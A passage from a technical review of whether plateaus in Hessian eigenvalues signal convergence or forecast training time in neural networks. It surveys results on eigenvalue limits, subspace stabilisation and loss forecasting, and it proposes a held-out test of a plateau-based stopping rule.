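If the weights converge to a point and the Hessian is continuous there, the Hessian converges too, and so do its eigenvalues. This follows from Weyl's inequality, by which no eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix moves by more than δ if a change to the matrix alters the curvature by at most δ in every direction. For example, if the curvature in every direction changes by at most 1,000 per unit of distance in weight space, every eigenvalue is within 1 of its final value once the weights are within 0.001 of their limit.

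Jaiswal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Low Rank Gradient Subspace Stabilization to Low-Rank Weights*, turn this into a theorem about training, which they apply to language models. They assume:

- a Lipschitz Hessian, meaning that the Hessian changes by at most a constant times the distance the weights move
- a Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz condition, which relates the size of the gradient to the remaining loss L − L* through an exponent θ, and from which they derive a power-law decay of the gradient
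- a fixed gap between the top r eigenvalues and the rest
- an architecture that keeps the weights and gradients bounded.

Each step moves the weights by η‖∇L‖, so it changes each eigenvalue by at most a constant times η‖∇L‖. If the gradient shrinks fast enough, these changes have a finite sum and the eigenvalues converge. This result doesn't depend on the gap between the rth and (r+1)th eigenvalues, but the bound on the eigenvectors does. By the Davis–Kahan theorem, the space spanned by the top r eigenvectors turns by at most the change in the Hessian divided by that gap.

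The published proof also misapplies the Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires the gradient to be at least a constant times (L − L*)^θ. The proof uses this lower bound as an upper bound. As a result, the theorem guarantees convergence only for θ above ½, which excludes an ordinary quadratic bowl, where θ is exactly ½ and gradient descent converges exponentially. A standard argument repairs the proof if every step lowers the loss by at least a fixed fraction of η‖∇L‖². The condition then limits the total distance the weights can travel, so the weights converge, and so do the eigenvalues. But steps at the edge of stability often raise the loss, and mini-batch noise at a constant learning rate can keep the weights moving indefinitely.

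Jaiswal and colleagues state in a second theorem that the gradient ends up entirely within the space spanned by the top eigenvectors. The quadratic valley with eigenvalues 20 and 0.1 is a counterexample. With a learning rate of 0.09 and both weights starting at 1, the error shrinks faster along the steep direction, so after 50 steps the gradient is over 200 times as large along the flat direction as along the steep one.

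### Which points an optimiser can settle at

Convergence also restricts the values at which the eigenvalues can settle. Bolte, Le and Pauwels (2025), in *Convergence of optimizers implies eigenvalue filtering at equilibrium*, prove that if full-batch gradient descent converges to a point, every Hessian eigenvalue there satisfies

0 ≤ λ ≤ 2/η

for almost every learning rate and starting point. Near a point that breaks either limit, the error along some eigenvector grows at each step, so training can reach the point only from an exceptional set of starting weights. Earlier proofs needed a quadratic loss, small steps or other technical conditions. This one needs only a twice-differentiable loss built from standard functions such as polynomials, exponentials and logarithms. It covers most networks with smooth activations, but not ReLU networks.

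With momentum, the upper limits are the ones Cohen and colleagues derived for quadratics. Sharpness-aware minimisation has a stricter limit. Its unnormalised form evaluates the gradient at w + ρ∇L(w) instead of at w. For η = 0.01 and ρ = 0.01, this lowers the largest eigenvalue allowed at a minimum from 200 to 100. However, the method can also settle at saddles with eigenvalues between −200 and −100, which plain gradient descent avoids.

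Training has not converged if the full-batch sharpness stays above 2/η or λmin stays clearly negative. A sharpness between 0 and 2/η does not show that training has converged, because the weights can still be moving at any value in that range.

The theory covers only full-batch training. When Bolte and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST with batches of 128, the top eigenvalues were smaller with momentum of 0.9 than without momentum, even though this momentum nearly doubles their theoretical limit. They suggest that batch noise is the reason, which would fit Andreyev and colleagues' finding that momentum lowers the plateau when batches are small. Alternatively, momentum may have made the effective learning rate ten times as large, so that the network's predictions became confident sooner and the curvature of its cross-entropy loss shrank further.

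### Steady eigenvalues without convergence

A plateau in the eigenvalues does not guarantee convergence. The eigenvalues of a quadratic loss are constant even when training diverges. In real networks at the edge of stability, λmax stays near 2/η for thousands of steps while the loss keeps falling. In Qi and colleagues' plain networks, the eigenvalues of the structure matrix settled at about the time the error began to fall.

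The whole spectrum can also take on its final shape very early. Ghorbani and colleagues tracked the Hessian spectrum of a ResNet-32 with about 460,000 weights on CIFAR-10. Large negative eigenvalues dominated the spectrum at initialisation but had disappeared after 400 steps, less than 1% of training. The shape then stabilised, with more than 99.99% of the eigenvalues close to zero. A rule that stopped training when the spectrum looked stable could have stopped this run almost at the start.

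A later plateau may last only until the learning rate changes. In the same ResNet-32, the spectrum was stable before the learning rate was cut at step 40,000 and stable again afterwards, but the large eigenvalues were much smaller after the cut. In full-batch training, however, Cohen and colleagues found that a cut let the sharpness rise. *On the Relation Between the Sharpest Directions of DNN Loss* (2018) reports that curvature grew after the cut when the first stage of training was short and shrank when it was longer. Final validation accuracy was lower with the short first stage. A longer first stage may make the network's predictions confident enough for the curvature of its loss to shrink, but the experiment did not test this.

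Alain and colleagues note that the Hessian can change even when its eigenvalues stay the same. For example, a matrix with eigenvalues 20 and 0.1 can rotate until its steep and flat directions swap. An optimiser that rescaled its steps using the old matrix would then take large steps in the direction that is now steep.

A plateau rule can also stop training much too late. In Gabdullin's longest runs, the eigenvalues kept falling for hundreds of epochs after accuracy had settled, so waiting for them to level off would have wasted most of the computation.

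### Equal sharpness, different training speeds

Even if a plateau does not mark the end of training, the size of the eigenvalues might still predict how fast training converges. On a quadratic, λmax alone does not determine the speed. At a learning rate of 0.09, gradient descent takes about 509 steps to shrink the error along the flat direction a hundredfold in the valley with eigenvalues 20 and 0.1, but only about 23 in one with eigenvalues 20 and 2.

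Ghorbani and colleagues found a similar contrast in image classifiers. They divided the largest eigenvalue by the K-th largest, where K is the number of classes, to measure how far the outliers stand out. In a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10, this ratio was consistently higher without batch normalisation. Adding or removing batch normalisation had the same effect on the outliers in a VGG network on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 on ImageNet.

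They propose two reasons why outliers slow training. One is the quadratic argument that a large λmax forces a small learning rate, which slows progress along the flat directions. Those directions matter because, in a converged ResNet-32 without batch normalisation, eigenvalues very close to zero made up almost half of the total magnitude of the spectrum.

The other reason is the direction of the gradients. After 9,000 steps without batch normalisation, almost 99% of the squared length of the mini-batch gradients lay in a few directions, which mostly coincided with the Hessian's outlier directions. The full gradient was also nearly perpendicular to the straight line from the current weights to the final ones, so a step along it barely reduced the distance to the final weights. Both effects were much weaker with batch normalisation.

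To test the explanation, they trained a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 with two versions of batch normalisation, one using statistics from the current batch and the other using statistics from the full dataset. Earlier work had found that full-dataset statistics make training slow and unstable, so they predicted that outliers would remain in that version. Strong outliers did remain, and training was much slower. But λmax was roughly the same in the two networks throughout training, so it could not have been used to predict which would train faster.

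Ghorbani and colleagues took a network already known to train slowly and made a prediction about its spectrum. They did not use eigenvalues to forecast the training time of new runs. Their experiment is stronger evidence than a simple association because they deliberately changed one component, but that component also affects the noise in the gradients. The outliers may therefore result from whatever slows training rather than cause the slowdown.

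Comparing eigenvalues between architectures is even riskier. Removing the skip connections from the ResNet-32 shrank all its eigenvalues substantially, even though skip connections usually make deep networks easier to train. At the end of training on ImageNet, the ResNet-18's negative eigenvalues had almost the same total magnitude as its positive ones (0.434 against 0.449), so a rule that stops training only when negative curvature disappears might never have stopped that run.

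### The top eigenvectors settle early

If a few fixed directions governed learning, the eigenvalues in those directions might be enough to predict it. Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, found evidence that seemed to support this idea. They trained a fully connected network on MNIST, and a small convolutional network and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. For each network, they computed the top ten Hessian eigenvectors, matching the number of classes, at various steps and measured how much the space spanned by these vectors overlapped between earlier and later steps. An overlap of 1 means the spaces are identical, and 0 means they are perpendicular.

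After about 100 steps, the space spanned by the top Hessian eigenvectors overlapped substantially with the same space much later in training. The next ten eigenvectors did not persist in this way. Nearly all of the gradient's squared length also soon lay in the top space. Gur-Ari and colleagues suggested that learning might take place mostly in this small, slowly changing space. Individual eigenvectors sometimes rotated quickly within it.

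The overlap between two nearby checkpoints has a weakness as evidence, because it is bound to be high if the weights have hardly moved. Liao and Kyrillidis (2026), in *Understanding the Subspace Stabilization of the Hessian and Gradient Covariance Matrix*, correct for this with the measure

instability = √(1 − overlap) / (distance the weights moved)

For example, if the overlap is 0.9999, the instability is 0.01 when the weights have moved a distance of 1 and 10 when they have moved 0.001.

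The experiments used three small networks trained by plain SGD at a constant learning rate. In a two-layer fully connected network on MNIST and a two-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the space spanned by the top nine eigenvectors, one fewer than the number of classes, had high overlap between successive checkpoints and low instability. Spaces spanned by more or fewer eigenvectors were less stable. In a three-layer convolutional network with batch normalisation, the overlap was still close to 1, but the space had not settled according to the instability measure.

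In the two stable cases, the top space nearly coincided with the span of the class gradients (each class's average gradient minus the overall average). Liao and Kyrillidis prove that, with infinitely small steps, this span turns slowly if the curvature outside it is small. The failed case had no clear gap between outliers and bulk, and the overlap between its class gradients and the top space was only about 0.6. The missing gap is consistent with Ghorbani and colleagues' finding that batch normalisation suppresses outliers, but this network was also deeper, so the cause is uncertain.

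Whether the leading eigenvector settles also depends on the optimiser. *Characterizing Optimizer-Dependent Training Dynamics Through Hessian Eigenvector Displacement and Localization* (Marjankowska, Modugno and Barucca, 2026) followed the single leading eigenvector of a small network for 100,000 steps on MNIST. It partly settled under SGD, but under Adam it ended up almost as different from its earlier direction as the leading eigenvectors of two random initialisations are from each other. The results on Fashion-MNIST were similar.

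If the top Hessian eigenspace settles at all, it does so within a few hundred steps, so its settling is little help in judging how close training is to its end.

### Progress comes mainly from the bulk

Gur-Ari and colleagues' suggestion assumes, as they state, that steps are small enough for the slope alone to determine the change in loss. This assumption fails at the edge of stability. Suppose the learning rate in the quadratic valley is 0.1, the steep weight is 0.1, and the flat weight is 1. About 99.75% of the squared gradient then lies along the steep direction, but the step moves the steep weight from 0.1 to −0.1, which leaves its contribution to the loss unchanged. The entire reduction in loss, about 0.001, comes from the flat direction.

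Song and colleagues tested real networks in 2024 by keeping only part of each update. As *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (2026) summarises their result, steps within the top space do not reliably lower the loss even when the gradient lies mostly there, whereas steps in the bulk do. Several groups have since obtained similar results:

- *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) used 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Training stopped making progress when confined to the top space, while training confined to the bulk followed the same loss curve as ordinary SGD. Bulk-only training from the start often matched or beat SGD's accuracy, but it frequently diverged at larger learning rates.
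- *BSFA* (2025) kept both parts of the update but scaled them separately after 4,000 steps. Scaling the top part barely changed the speed of convergence, while scaling the bulk part changed it markedly.
- *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) studied training in which several machines update their own copies of a network and periodically average them. Keeping only the top part of the averaged update made the loss stall or diverge. Keeping only the bulk part closely matched normal training.

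λmax is a poor guide to how much progress remains because it measures curvature in the directions that limit the step size, while most of the lasting reduction in loss takes place in directions whose eigenvalues are small and hard to measure.

### When a fixed Hessian predicts the later loss

A steady Hessian can still be useful for extrapolating the loss. In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested how far ahead this works in a language model with 150 million weights, trained on 3 billion tokens. At every tenth of the run, they froze the gradient and curvature of each batch's loss at their values for the current weights. They then trained on these quadratic losses for another tenth of the run, with the same optimiser state and learning-rate schedule, and evaluated the resulting weights on the true loss.

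The table gives the share of the full run for which the quadratic predicted the fall in loss to within 10%. Each test lasted 10% of the full run, so the share cannot exceed 10%.

| Batch size | From 50% of training | From 70% | From 80% | From 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 1.0% | 5.5% | 9.0% |
| 64 | 0.0% | 1.9% | 5.2% | 8.4% |
| 1,024 | 1.9% | 4.8% | 6.5% | 10.0% |

The quadratic approximation stopped predicting the loss almost at once early in training, but late in training it predicted the loss over a substantial stretch with its curvature held fixed. The learning rate was falling in these runs, which keeps the weights closer to the point of expansion, but Meterez and colleagues report a similar pattern at a constant learning rate with averaged weights.

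The loss was still falling during the stretches that the quadratic predicted well. A fixed Hessian therefore makes it possible to forecast the loss, but does not imply that the loss will stop changing. λmax and λmin alone would not have been enough for this forecast, which used the full Gauss–Newton matrix and the gradients, and required running the optimiser on the quadratic.

### Forecasting training time from the kernel matrix

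The nearest thing to a real forecast from a spectrum concerns fine-tuning, in which a network already trained on one dataset continues on another. Zancato, Achille and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Training Time Without Training*, predict how many steps a network will need to reach a given training loss. They assume that fine-tuning moves the weights so little that the kernel matrix K stays fixed. For squared error and small full-batch steps, the loss after t steps is then

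L(t) = Σₖ cₖ² exp(−2ηλₖt)

where λₖ is the k-th eigenvalue of K and cₖ is the component of the initial error along its eigenvector.

Training time depends as much on the error's components along the eigenvectors as on the eigenvalues. In the earlier two-input example, where the eigenvalues are 1.9 and 0.1, training can take nineteen times as long on a task whose error lies along the eigenvector with the smaller eigenvalue as on one whose error lies along the other. Fine-tuning is fast when the directions with large eigenvalues already separate the classes.

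SGD and cross-entropy have no such simple formula, so they solved the equations numerically, with a term for batch noise. They tested the method by fine-tuning an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18 on five-class tasks from several datasets, with up to 150 images per class and various learning rates and batch sizes. In 95% of cases, the prediction was within 13% of the true number of steps for full-batch gradient descent and within 20% for SGD. The calculation took between 1/45 and 1/30 of the compute needed for training.

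These forecasts were made before fine-tuning began, but they do not use a plateau in the eigenvalues. The method needs the kernel's eigenvectors and the initial errors, and it assumes that the kernel stays fixed, which is false for ordinary classifiers trained from scratch. Zancato and colleagues also point out that their formula always gives a loss curve that falls steeply and then flattens, whereas the loss of a network trained from scratch may plateau before it falls.

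### Cheaper signals, and warnings of instability

Eigenvalues would be useful for deciding when to stop training only if they improved on signals that take much less computation. Each Hessian-vector product takes about as much computation as two gradients, so a measurement with 100 Lanczos iterations on the full training set takes about as much as 200 epochs, which may exceed the whole training run. Using a small sample takes less computation but exaggerates the extreme eigenvalues.

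Schneider and colleagues group the signals in their monitoring tool by running time. The gradient norm, the update size and the distance from the initial weights are in the fastest group, and λmax is in the slowest. The fastest signals alone can distinguish runs that have the same loss curve. If the updates are large but the distance from the initial weights has stopped growing, the network is probably bouncing between the walls of a valley, and a lower learning rate may help. If the updates are tiny, the gradient norm shows whether the surface is flat or the learning rate is too small.

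Gradients can also supply a stopping rule. Even at the best possible weights, the gradient on a finite training set is not exactly zero, because the set is only a sample. *Early Stopping without a Validation Set* (2017) proposes stopping when the gradient is no larger than this sampling noise would produce, which leaves all the labelled data available for training. *Instance-dependent Early Stopping* (2025) instead stops training on each example once the network has mastered it. Neither a steady λmax nor a small gradient can replace validation accuracy when the goal is accuracy on new images, because validation accuracy measures that goal directly.

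λmax has a better-supported use as a warning of instability. *A Loss Curvature Perspective on Training Instability in Deep Learning* (2021) describes a model that started below the stability limit but diverged around step 90. Its λmax had already risen above 2/η. Measuring the curvature only at initialisation would have missed the problem. *Taming Curvature* (2026) reduces the number of power iterations by about a factor of ten, which makes it practical to track the curvature of models with billions of weights and keep it within the optimiser's limit. The warning can be a false alarm, though, because λmax also crosses 2/η whenever training enters the edge of stability without diverging.

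### A held-out test of the plateau rule

No published study appears to have fixed a plateau rule in advance and then scored its forecasts on new training runs. Such a test would be feasible with small image classifiers:

| Part of the test | Proposed choice |
|---|---|
| Networks | VGG11 without batch normalisation, ResNet-18 with it, and a small vision transformer |
| Data | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with validation images set aside |
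| Losses | Cross-entropy, cross-entropy with label smoothing, and squared error |
| Optimisers | SGD with momentum, and AdamW |
| Schedules | Constant learning rate, and cosine decay |
| Repeats | Three random seeds per combination, giving 216 runs of 100 epochs |
| Held-out runs | All 72 runs of the vision transformer |
| Horizons | The next 10 epochs, and the end of the run |

The learning rates should cover a range wide enough for some runs to fail. Every five epochs, the researchers would measure λmax and λmin on the same 5,000 training images, along with the extreme eigenvalues of the structure matrix. For AdamW they would also measure the rescaled sharpness. With 100 Lanczos iterations each time, the Hessian measurements alone would take about four times as much compute as the training. A few measurements on the full training set would show how much the sample distorts the curves.

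At each checkpoint, a forecaster would predict the training loss at both horizons and give the probability that validation accuracy will rise by more than half a percentage point before the run ends. There should be three baselines. The first predicts no change, and the second extrapolates a curve fitted to the loss so far. The third and most demanding is a regression on the epoch number, the past and planned learning rates, the recent slope of the loss, the gradient norm, the update size and the validation accuracy. It must include the learning rate schedule because cosine decay makes the loss and the eigenvalues settle together at the end of the run, which could be predicted from elapsed training time alone.

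The eigenvalue forecaster would be the same regression with the eigenvalues and their recent changes added as inputs. The researchers would choose its settings and the definition of a plateau using only the two convolutional networks. They would score loss forecasts by the average error in the logarithm of the loss. They would score probabilities by the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1.

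A reasonable standard for success would be an error at least 5% lower than that of the best baseline on the vision transformer, with a confidence interval that excludes zero improvement. Checkpoints within a run resemble one another, as do runs that differ only in their seed, so the interval should come from resampling whole combinations of settings. The plateau rule should also be compared with a standard rule that stops when validation accuracy has not improved for a set number of epochs. If both rules are tuned to stop at the same average epoch, the better one is whichever loses less accuracy relative to full training.
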